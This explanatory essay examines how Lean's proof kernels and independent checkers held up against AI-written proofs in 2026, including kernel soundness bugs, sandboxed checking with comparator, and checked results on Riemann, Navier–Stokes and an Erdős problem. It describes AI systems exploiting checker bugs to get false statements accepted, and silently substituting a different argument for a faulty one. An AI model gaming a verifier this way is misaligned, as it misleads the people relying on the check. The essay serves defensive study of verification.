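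The objection is strongest where people have built the environment themselves. Chip makers choose materials and voltages so that each gate behaves like a simple logical function, and a chip contains only a few kinds of gate, repeated many times. People can therefore trust a model of a chip nearly as much as the hardware on which a kernel runs. Smith borrows the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas whose relevant objects and relationships are clear and regular. His examples include warehouse inventories and, to a lesser extent, the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. Negotiations, teaching and anything else that depends on what people intend are far less systematic. Barwise similarly argues that a full proof that a computer system does its job would need a model of its users, including their beliefs, desires and physical abilities. Next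 to that, he writes, "modeling the computer, or the solar system, is a piece of cake."

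## How small proof checkers have held up against AI-written proofs

A checker's good record is evidence of its reliability only if people would notice when it failed. In July and August 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean's official kernel accept a false statement. Lean's developers published an explanation of each one, so outsiders can see in some detail how a kernel fails and how people fix it.

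In Lean, False is a statement that has no proof. Every other statement follows from it, so anyone who gets a kernel to accept a proof of False can then prove any statement. People looking for soundness bugs therefore try to prove False.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz procedure halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it.

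On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof had no visible gaps, because it never used "sorry", the keyword that Lean users write in place of a missing step. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report. They also published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

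The fault concerned data types that contain other data types, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a helper type. The helper left out any parameter that the type's contents never used, so the kernel never checked what the definition supplied for that parameter and could miss an expression there that broke the rules. Someone writing Lean in the usual way would not have run into this, because the part of Lean that reads their file checks the definition first. To trigger the fault, a person or an AI system had to write a metaprogram, a program that builds Lean definitions, and have it send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers call this an implementation bug, meaning that the rules of Lean's logic were fine but the kernel failed to apply one of them.

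Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the spot that the official kernel skipped, but a week-old version of Nanoda also accepted the false proof because of a different bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, that version did not verify that the expression named the right kind of record. The false proof had an expression that named the wrong kind in the spot that the official kernel skipped.

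Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug a week before Gopinathan's report, and the current version of Nanoda already had a fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

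Carneiro's lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, because its code for these data types is a translation of the official code. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. Lean 4 came out officially in 2023, so if that range is right, nobody reported the fault for about three years.

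### Four levels of checking

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author was trying to write a valid one. A malicious proof is constructed to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and Lean's developers include unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. An AI system can belong there without trying to deceive anyone, because if it keeps making attempts until the kernel accepts one, it may find a bug before it finds a valid proof.

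The developers describe four levels of checking, each of which catches more than the one before:

1. Look at the editor. Two blue check marks beside a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports. This is enough for everyday work.
2. List the axioms. A command prints every axiom that the proof depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean has three standard ones. If a library somewhere underneath contains a "sorry", the blue marks still appear, but the list shows an additional axiom.
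3. Replay the stored proof. A tool called lean4checker reads the proofs that Lean saved while building the project and passes them through the kernel again. This catches code that slipped a theorem into Lean's records without the kernel seeing it.
4. Use comparator, a tool designed for proofs from a hostile source.

Comparator is necessary because a Lean file is also a program. Building it runs the author's code, which can do anything on the user's computer, including tampering with the checks. The user first writes the theorem statement in their own file, called the challenge. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate the code from the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof object to a file. The export contains only data, so reading it does not run the author's code. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks the export's format, checks the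 proof with the official kernel, Nanoda or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge. Peano Lab keeps the user's original formula away from its search component for the same reason.

A case from September 2026 shows what the second level can catch. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short proof of Fermat's last theorem that received blue check marks in Lean 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the underlying fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The fault was outside the kernel, in the compiled version of a text-handling function. In one extreme case, the compiled version gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. Lean lets a proof hand a long calculation to compiled code, which runs much faster than the kernel's own computation, and accept the result as an axiom.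 A proof could therefore use both answers to derive a contradiction, and then prove anything.

The kernel worked correctly, since the proof assumed the compiled answer was right. When the company listed the proof's axioms, it found a fourth beside the standard three. A proof that uses compiled code like this adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with every library function that has a separate fast version. Other kernels cannot check such a proof, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Lean's contributors merged a fix for the more serious part of the problem, a memory error, about three hours after the report, and fixed the disagreement within five days.

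### Faults in the official kernel

Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least nine faults that could let the official kernel accept a false statement. Most were missing checks. For each fault, the table gives a safeguard that would still have stopped a false proof.

| Release with the fix | Kind of fault | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | No check for undeclared names in certain definitions | Comparator |
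| July 28 | No check on unused parameters (the Collatz case) | The current version of Nanoda |
| August 10 | A gap in the system that divides Lean code into modules | Comparator |
| August 10 | Failure to recognise that some expressions might stand for statements, as opposed to data | Another kernel, such as Nanoda |
| August 10 | A clash with names that the kernel uses internally | Comparator |
| August 21 | Wrong answers about whether something is a statement | Probably lean4lean, but not Nanoda |
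| August 21 | Stored answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Nanoda |
| August 21 | A counter that could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not run on Lean's own runtime |
| August 21 | Errors in an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers | Kernels that do not use that library |

Patrick Hulin found the July 22 fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The developers considered it minor because exploiting it required running code in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had more direct ways to cheat. The Collatz fault was worse. The bad definition survived the export, so the fault could get past comparator as well, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

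After the Collatz case, the developers reviewed the surrounding code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fixed known soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one fixed a possible bug. The other six tightened checks that nobody knew how to exploit to prove a false statement.

The last four rows come from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault with the stored answers, which he had found using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. The kernel's method for comparing expressions never declares unequal ones equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its positive answers and chained them together, so if it had found *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*,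 it counted *a* and *c* as equal too. Each such inference is reasonable on its own, but the chaining meant that the kernel could reject a comparison and later accept the same one, and a carefully built input could exploit the change.

The input did this while Lean's kernel was generating an induction rule, like the one for whole numbers described earlier. The kernel generates such a rule for every new data type. The two halves of this rule were inconsistent, which allowed a proof of False. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that replaying the exported proof through an affected version did not catch the error, because the kernel made the same mistake again. Kernels that built the rule with different code rejected the proof. The official kernel now checks each rule it generates before using it.

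In the other August 21 case that involved statements, Nanoda accepted the false proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a kernel must prevent data from being extracted from a proof, or different pieces of data would count as equal. The official kernel sometimes failed to recognise a statement as a statement, so it skipped this precaution. The developers also had to fix a copy of the faulty code in another file.

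The memory counter and the arithmetic library sit beneath the kernel, in the parts of the trusted base that people are least likely to count when judging a kernel's size. Excluding these two leaves seven faults, which is more than would be expected in a kernel of this size at the bug rate for space-mission code, and probably far fewer than at the rate for production software.

### Several kernels and a public test bench

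Lean's developers responded to the July fault partly by promising to invest in more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, which started in January 2026, makes these checkers easier to compare. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and finally by speed. A checker may decline a test it cannot handle, and a crash counts as declining.

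In results from late November 2026, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. One of the nine, vow-lean-kernel, was written entirely by an AI agent in Vow, a new programming language intended for AI agents. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two invalid proofs.

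When people find a fault in one kernel, they turn it into a test for all the others. The fault behind the Collatz proof is now a public test, as the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains, so anyone writing a new kernel can check in milliseconds whether it has the same fault. The collection of invalid proofs has grown from the 49 counted in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. In January, James Hanson noted in Lean's discussion forum that the arena listed one wrongly accepted proof for Nanoda. By late November, Nanoda had none.

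Lean Kernel Arena entries that are variants of one another add less assurance than independent ones. Sonanoda, for instance, is a modified copy of Nanoda, so it may have inherited Nanoda's bugs. The kernel described in the Arena's *Checker "kiota"* is better evidence because its author wrote it from scratch. It gave no wrong verdicts and declined five tests.

The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels, which is that people have written them in different programming languages and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument about bugs triggered by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two kernels has a bug that an honest proof triggers once in a million times. If the bugs are unrelated, an honest proof will trigger both about once in a trillion times.

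The argument is weaker when someone is searching for bugs, because it no longer matters how rarely honest proofs would trigger them. If each of two kernels has an even chance of containing a usable bug, the chance that both do is one in four. The searcher also needs a single file that exploits both bugs, which is usually harder than exploiting each one separately. The Collatz proof got past both kernels because the official kernel ignored one spot, so anything Nanoda would overlook could be put there. The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people who rely on it need the current version of both kernels. Three weeks later, in the August 21 release, the developers reported a false proof that both kernels accepted for closely related reasons.

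### Checkers that people have proved correct

A proof that a kernel is correct covers every possible file, including files that exploit bugs nobody has thought of, which no number of tests can do.

Carneiro reported in 2024 that his partial verification of lean4lean had already led to one soundness bug being found and fixed. A partial proof can miss faults in the parts it doesn't cover, which is how lean4lean could contain a translated copy of the Collatz bug. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* now shows it accepting no invalid proofs and wrongly rejecting seven valid ones, which is inconvenient but cannot lead anyone to believe a false theorem.

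In November 2026, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative checked a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis using two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, along with other kernels and an inert export. In a joint statement reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they said that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. In the arena, con-leche, which is written in Lean, checks Mathlib in 17 minutes, and con-ron, written in Rust, takes under 10. Both are faster than the official kernel. Each declined nine tests and gave no wrong verdicts.

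Such a proof compares the checker with a formal description of Lean's logic, and people still have to read that description and judge that it is right. Another kernel has to check the proof, though an honest proof is unlikely to use a bug in that kernel by accident. Gödel's theorem limits such a proof, as it limited Harrison's for HOL Light, so the consistency of the logic remains an assumption. The compiler and the hardware also have to be trusted. Together, these are much less to trust than 20,000 lines of unverified C++.

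### What Lean's developers still ask people to assume

Even for a proof that has passed comparator, the Lean Language Reference lists five remaining assumptions:

- Lean's logic is sound.
- The parts of comparator that connect the other tools work correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No implementation bug affects all the checkers at once.
- The theorem statement in the challenge file contains no human error and does not mislead.

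The Collatz proof violated the spirit of the fourth assumption, although it used a different bug in each of the two kernels. People can work on the first four assumptions by writing another kernel, replacing the sandbox, or publishing a proof about the logic, and this work benefits every later theorem.

The fifth assumption concerns intent, and people have to check it again for each new theorem. Like Pollack, the developers tell doubtful users to read the statement and the definitions behind it. They warn especially about custom notation, because a Lean library can change what a displayed symbol means. Some independent checkers can print the statement in a raw form that custom notation does not affect.

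### Contradiction as an alarm

Gopinathan's short proof of False left no doubt that the Collatz fault was real. A disproof of the conjecture would have been surprising but not impossible, so to reject Kumar's proof on its own, people would have had to find the bad step in it. Anyone can run a proof of False and, if a kernel accepts it, tell that something is wrong without knowing any number theory. The developers could then compare the code with the rules of the logic to see which check was missing.

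An accepted proof of False reveals a fault even when every kernel shares it. In August, the official kernel and Nanoda both accepted the same proof of False. Comparing their verdicts would have shown nothing unusual, but the statement they had accepted showed that both were wrong.

Disagreement between kernels is also a warning sign, since they cannot both be right about whether a proof follows the rules. However, the arena contains 30 corner cases for which its maintainers allow either verdict, because nobody knows how to use them to prove a false theorem.

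A clear sign of failure also makes it easier to automate the search for bugs, because an AI agent can try many inputs and see at once from the kernel's verdict whether one has worked. OpenAI's agent could write two exploits for the same fault partly because it had this definite target. The same target would help someone who wants to pass off a false theorem, and that person would have no reason to report the bug.

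The published record therefore contains only faults that somebody found and reported. Nine in a month could mean that searchers have now found most of the faults, or that AI models have only recently become good enough to start finding them. A perfect score in the arena shows that a kernel avoids known mistakes. If someone used an unknown fault to prove a plausible theorem, nobody would notice unless another kernel rejected the proof or somebody found the same fault and used it to prove False.

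A proof of False can also expose an error in a world model, but only after someone adds an observation. In the braking example, an engineer could enter the reading of 4 from a wet road as a formal statement. A kernel would then accept a proof of False from that reading and the assumption that the brakes always achieve 8. Without the reading, the assumption is wrong but consistent, so an AI system would find no contradiction in it however long it searched.

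For a specification, people have to provide the outside help. A specification can contradict an example that somebody has written down, such as the factors of 14 in Smith's case, but it can't contradict something people want but haven't written down. The 40-metre stopping rule didn't account for the driver behind, and nobody can derive False from that omission.

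## What checked theorems turned out to say: cases from mathematics and software

After a kernel accepts a proof, people still have to work out what the proved statement means. Since late 2025 they have done this for several famous open problems. One statement was the result mathematicians had sought for more than a century, while another was far easier to prove than the problem people had in mind.

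### The Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for a number *s* greater than 1 and extends naturally to the complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even integers. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would reveal a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed.

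Alpöge published a four-page note along with 175,187 Lean files, which total 17,374,215 lines according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He told reporters that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to the Hindustan Times. In a passage quoted by Mint, he also conceded that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Since nobody could vouch for the proof by reading it, confidence in it had to come from the checkers and the theorem's statement.

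The checkers found no problems. Within a day, dozens of people compiled the files without an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, in which every file compiled and passed a replay through Lean's official kernel. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche, one of the checkers with its own correctness proof, took a little over three. Lean4lean also accepted all the files, although five passed only after Sutherland raised the limit on the number of computation steps.

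None of this showed that the theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, published by International Business Times on the first day, noted that experts still had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly and contained no hidden assumptions. They did this in four ways.

Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that version the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In ordinary notation, it reads: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Excluding 1 keeps that choice from affecting the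 hypothesis.

A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, which is more technical than the sum above. Mathlib contains a proof that the two agree wherever the sum converges. Loeffler and Stoll's project used these definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor greater than 1. A seriously wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof. Loeffler and Stoll wrote the definition before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to make his proof easier.

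Contributors to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* say that people who receive claimed Lean proofs often have to reply that the author has changed the theorem statement or assumed extra axioms. One contributor recommends a challenge file that imports nothing outside Mathlib, because it gives both sides a clear target. For the Riemann Hypothesis, unwire.hk reports that two independent tools compared the proved statement with Mathlib's and found them identical. Sutherland also used a comparison feature in con-leche to confirm that the files prove five specified statements. These include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function to which mathematicians hope to extend it. Such comparisons are mechanical, because they check one string of symbols against another.

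The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis, or anything like it, as an extra axiom.

**Equivalent statements.** Sutherland also tested whether he could use the result to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. An equivalent that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002 shows why this is worth doing. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number *n* ≥ 1,

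σ(*n*) ≤ H + eᴴ ln H.

For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right side is about 28.3. This inequality contains no complex numbers and no zeta function, so a person with a little school mathematics can check its formal version. If someone derives the inequality in Lean from the result, an error in Mathlib's definition of ζ no longer matters, because Lagarias proved that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Readers then have to judge only the much simpler formula and Lagarias's proof.

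In a joint statement on November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the theorem was stated and proved correctly. The next day, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft that explains the methods to his colleagues. So the reading, explaining and reuse that De Millo and his co-authors considered essential began only after people already believed the theorem.

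### Navier–Stokes and option C

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a solution to another of Clay's prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in finite time, which they call a blowup. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a blowup.

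Charles Fefferman wrote the official problem statement in 2000. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Option | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed, if smooth | For some smooth start and some force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
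| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

A and C could both be true, though they look like opposites. The opposite of A is that some smooth start leads to a blowup with no force. A proof of that would also prove C, since the force in C can be zero. But a blowup that needs a force would prove C and leave A open.

OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's total energy stays finite while the speed in a shrinking, stretching vortex grows without limit.

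The problem is still difficult when a force is allowed, because the force must stay smooth even at the moment when the speed becomes infinite. Without that requirement, someone could choose any flow, put it into the equations, and define the force as the difference between the two sides. OpenAI explains that in its solution the terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity all grow very large but cancel so precisely that the remainder, which is the force, is smooth.

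A paper posted nine days later showed how much depends on this remainder. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, considered flows with two features of OpenAI's solution. The first is that the flow is exactly symmetric about an axis inside a small core around the point where the blowup would happen. The second is that the flow's average around the axis grows no faster than certain rates. They proved that such a flow cannot blow up if the force is analytic. A function is analytic if its values in any small region fix its values everywhere, and a force of zero qualifies. Their argument has three main steps:

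1. An analytic force makes the velocity analytic in space at every moment before the supposed blowup.
2. Rotate the flow about the axis and compare it with the original. The two agree inside the core, so, being analytic, they agree throughout the surrounding region. The whole flow there is therefore symmetric.
3. Zooming in on the supposed blowup point shows that a fully symmetric flow with these growth rates stays finite.

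OpenAI's force avoids this conclusion because it is zero outside a bounded region but not inside it, which is impossible for an analytic function. In October, Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu reached the same conclusion from a weaker condition in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows* (2026). They required only that the curl of the force, which measures how it swirls at each point, look the same after any rotation about the axis. A force that drives a blowup of this kind must therefore have a curl that changes under some rotation about the axis.

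*Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) describes the September result as proof that OpenAI's method can never be extended to the problem without a force. That is fair for flows with both features, but the theorem does not exclude an unforced blowup that lacks one of them. Constantin and colleagues do not claim to have verified OpenAI's proof.

Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that Clay's question now has an answer, but the most important question about these equations is still open. By this account, most experts had always thought of the problem without a force. Diego Córdoba disagrees. He thinks including a force "makes complete sense" because every known fluid is under some external force. He has a stake in the matter, because he and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the method of building special forces that OpenAI's solution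 takes further.

Howlett says the language model found a loophole in the question. According to OpenAI, however, its staff assigned options A and B to some groups of AI agents and options C and D to others. The agents that succeeded were working on an option that people had given them and Fefferman had published 26 years earlier. Human mathematicians had been pursuing the same option.

The dispute is about which theorem was worth proving, and no one in it has found a mistake in the theorem. A kernel can't settle the dispute because it has nothing to compare the statement with. Option C was public all that time, and mathematicians could have pointed out at any moment that it differed from what most of them cared about, but the difference became controversial only when somebody proved Option C.

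### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a different complaint in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof. OpenAI's agents had produced the written proof first, and its GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that some intermediate estimates differ.

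One of them concerns functions that repeat in two directions. The argument has to undo a derivative taken in a fixed direction *v*. Mathematicians do this by splitting the function F into waves, each with a frequency *k* that is a pair of whole numbers, and dividing each wave by *v*·*k*. This divisor can be close to zero, so the division may enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |*k*|. A bound on four extra derivatives of F limits the original waves to a size of about (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁴. After the division, their size is at most about (1 + |*k*|)⁻³, which is small enough for the sum over all frequencies to be finite. The written proof therefore controls the first *m* derivatives of the result using *m* + 4 derivatives of F.

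The Lean proof uses *m* + 5, which makes its estimate weaker because it requires more of F for the same conclusion. The weaker estimate is still enough to prove the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order and the fifth extra one is always available.

The other example is a bound on the effect of the pressure, used in showing that two solutions must be the same. The written proof and the Lean proof split an integral in different ways and apply different inequalities, and their bounds are hard to compare.

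Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They take no position on whether the written proof is also correct, but argue that the Lean code does not establish that it is. When an AI system has to turn a written argument into a Lean proof of a fixed statement, any proof that Lean accepts counts as success. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system is likely to end up proving the statement with a different argument.

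They demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for this proof in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might have concluded that the faulty argument was correct.

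They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving an ambiguity in the text can require settling an arbitrarily difficult mathematical question. This result concerns the worst cases among all possible texts, so it is only weak evidence about how hard it is to check one short theorem statement. A reader who cares only whether the theorem is true needs to check only that statement.

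The mismatch does matter to people who want to use the written paper. A mathematician who borrows the estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives for another problem cannot cite the Lean proof to support it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", although he and others believe the proof is right. In November, Lei and Ren completed a two-part account meant to be readable with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). They claim no original mathematics for the account.

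### An Erdős problem with a missing condition

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems scattered across many papers, and AI systems have been working through them. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's AI system Aristotle on number 124 in an online catalogue of these problems. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted.

The problem starts with some whole numbers *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Write out the powers of each:

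- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Can every sufficiently large whole number be made by adding up entries from these lists, using each entry at most once?

In this form the problem is easy. For any entry *x*, the smaller entries in the list for *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), by the usual formula for adding powers. Across all the lists, the smaller entries add up to at least (*x* − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), which is at least *x* − 1. So each entry is at most one more than the sum of the smaller entries. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every whole number can then be made.

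The argument relies on the 1 at the start of each list. Without the 1s, the combined lists for 3, 4 and 7 begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum of these numbers equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. Whether the gaps eventually stop is a much harder question. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the version without the condition.

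Carefully comparing the Lean statement with those two papers would not have revealed the mistake, because the papers already contained it. The clue was how easy the problem turned out to be. An unexpectedly simple solution to a problem that has been open for decades is a good reason to reread its statement. This test can raise a false alarm, because some old problems are easy but have had little attention. It can also miss an error if the missing condition leaves a problem that is easier than intended but still hard.

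### What the developers of seL4 assume

Statements about software have to describe a machine as well as mathematical objects. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware (and has no connection with the kernel of a proof assistant). Its developers used Isabelle to prove that the code does what an abstract specification requires. On the project's website, they list what the proof takes for granted:

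- About 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The code that manages the processor's caches and its stored memory addresses is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave themselves.
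- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the proof about confidentiality needs this.

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false, because a program can learn secrets from how long operations take. They also say that one part of their reasoning about memory depends on their having identified all the necessary conditions by hand, so they could have missed one.

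In Zave and Jackson's terms, most of the list belongs to K, the domain knowledge. The list is unusually good documentation. A customer can read it, notice for instance that their network card writes directly to memory, and address that. Engineers can test the start-up code or review the 340 lines. But these questions come up again each time somebody installs seL4 on a new computer. The developers put the list together through experience and care, and no program can check whether it is complete.

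### Faults in verified distributed systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, research projects that had produced programs with machine-checked proofs for coordinating computers over a network. They read the code and documentation and tested the programs, concentrating on the places where verified code met unverified code. They found 16 faults, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results.

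| Where the fault was | Number |
|---|---|
| The shim, unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The last row is strong evidence for verification. Faults in protocols of this kind are common even in mature software without proofs, but here the proofs seem to have removed such faults from the part they covered.

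Many of the other faults came from false assumptions about the surroundings. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. The shim sent its messages using UDP, an internet protocol that allows duplicates, and a duplicate could leave the computers with inconsistent data. Any network engineer would have recognised the assumption as wrong, but it was true in the model, so the proof went through. One of the tool faults was in IronFleet, where the software that ran the checks could treat a prover crash as a successful proof.

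Fonseca and his colleagues then built a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code. It could detect 13 of the 16 faults. This is encouraging because the boundary is a small part of a system, and people can concentrate their tests there. But they designed the toolkit after finding the faults, so we cannot infer from this result what share of unknown faults it would catch.

### lean-zip

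Lean-zip is a compression library in Lean, written largely by AI agents. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. In 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz proof to a proof of False, reported that he had set an AI agent to fuzz the library, running it on huge numbers of damaged or random inputs to see whether it crashed.

After more than 100 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two faults elsewhere. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. This fault let a small malicious file crash the program by making it try to allocate an enormous amount of memory.

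The theorem does not rule out either fault. It covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no normal compression program would produce. A user who hears that a compression library "has been proved correct" probably assumes that it can safely open an untrusted file. Someone could state that safety property as a theorem too, but the round-trip property is the more obvious thing to prove, and it sounds as if it covers everything a compression library does.

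The runtime fault resembles the memory error that Lean's developers fixed in August 2026. Lean's logic describes an array as a mathematical list of values. The runtime has to store that array in a computer's limited memory, and a proof about the list does not cover how the runtime stores it.

### What makes a statement easy to check

Conditions for checking the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis were nearly ideal. The statement takes a few lines, compared with 17 million for the proof. Other people had already written the definitions and used them to prove other theorems, and there were simpler equivalent statements to try. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the hypothesis means since long before computers. The Lean community took about a day to settle whether the formal statement was correct.

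Other cases lack one or more of these advantages. The Navier–Stokes problem had a precise official wording, but people disagreed about whether the force belonged in it. For the Erdős problem, readers had to reconstruct a mathematician's intent from papers that did not match. Still, in each of these cases a person could compare the statement with another text or an expert's opinion. A model of a distributed system has to be compared with networks and hardware, and the people who know most about those may be unable to read the formal model.

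A guarantee about an AI system acting in the world would be closer to the software cases, but harder. Most of the system's world model and specification would have no equivalent of Lagarias's inequality, because there is usually no simple formula from which the system's safety would follow.

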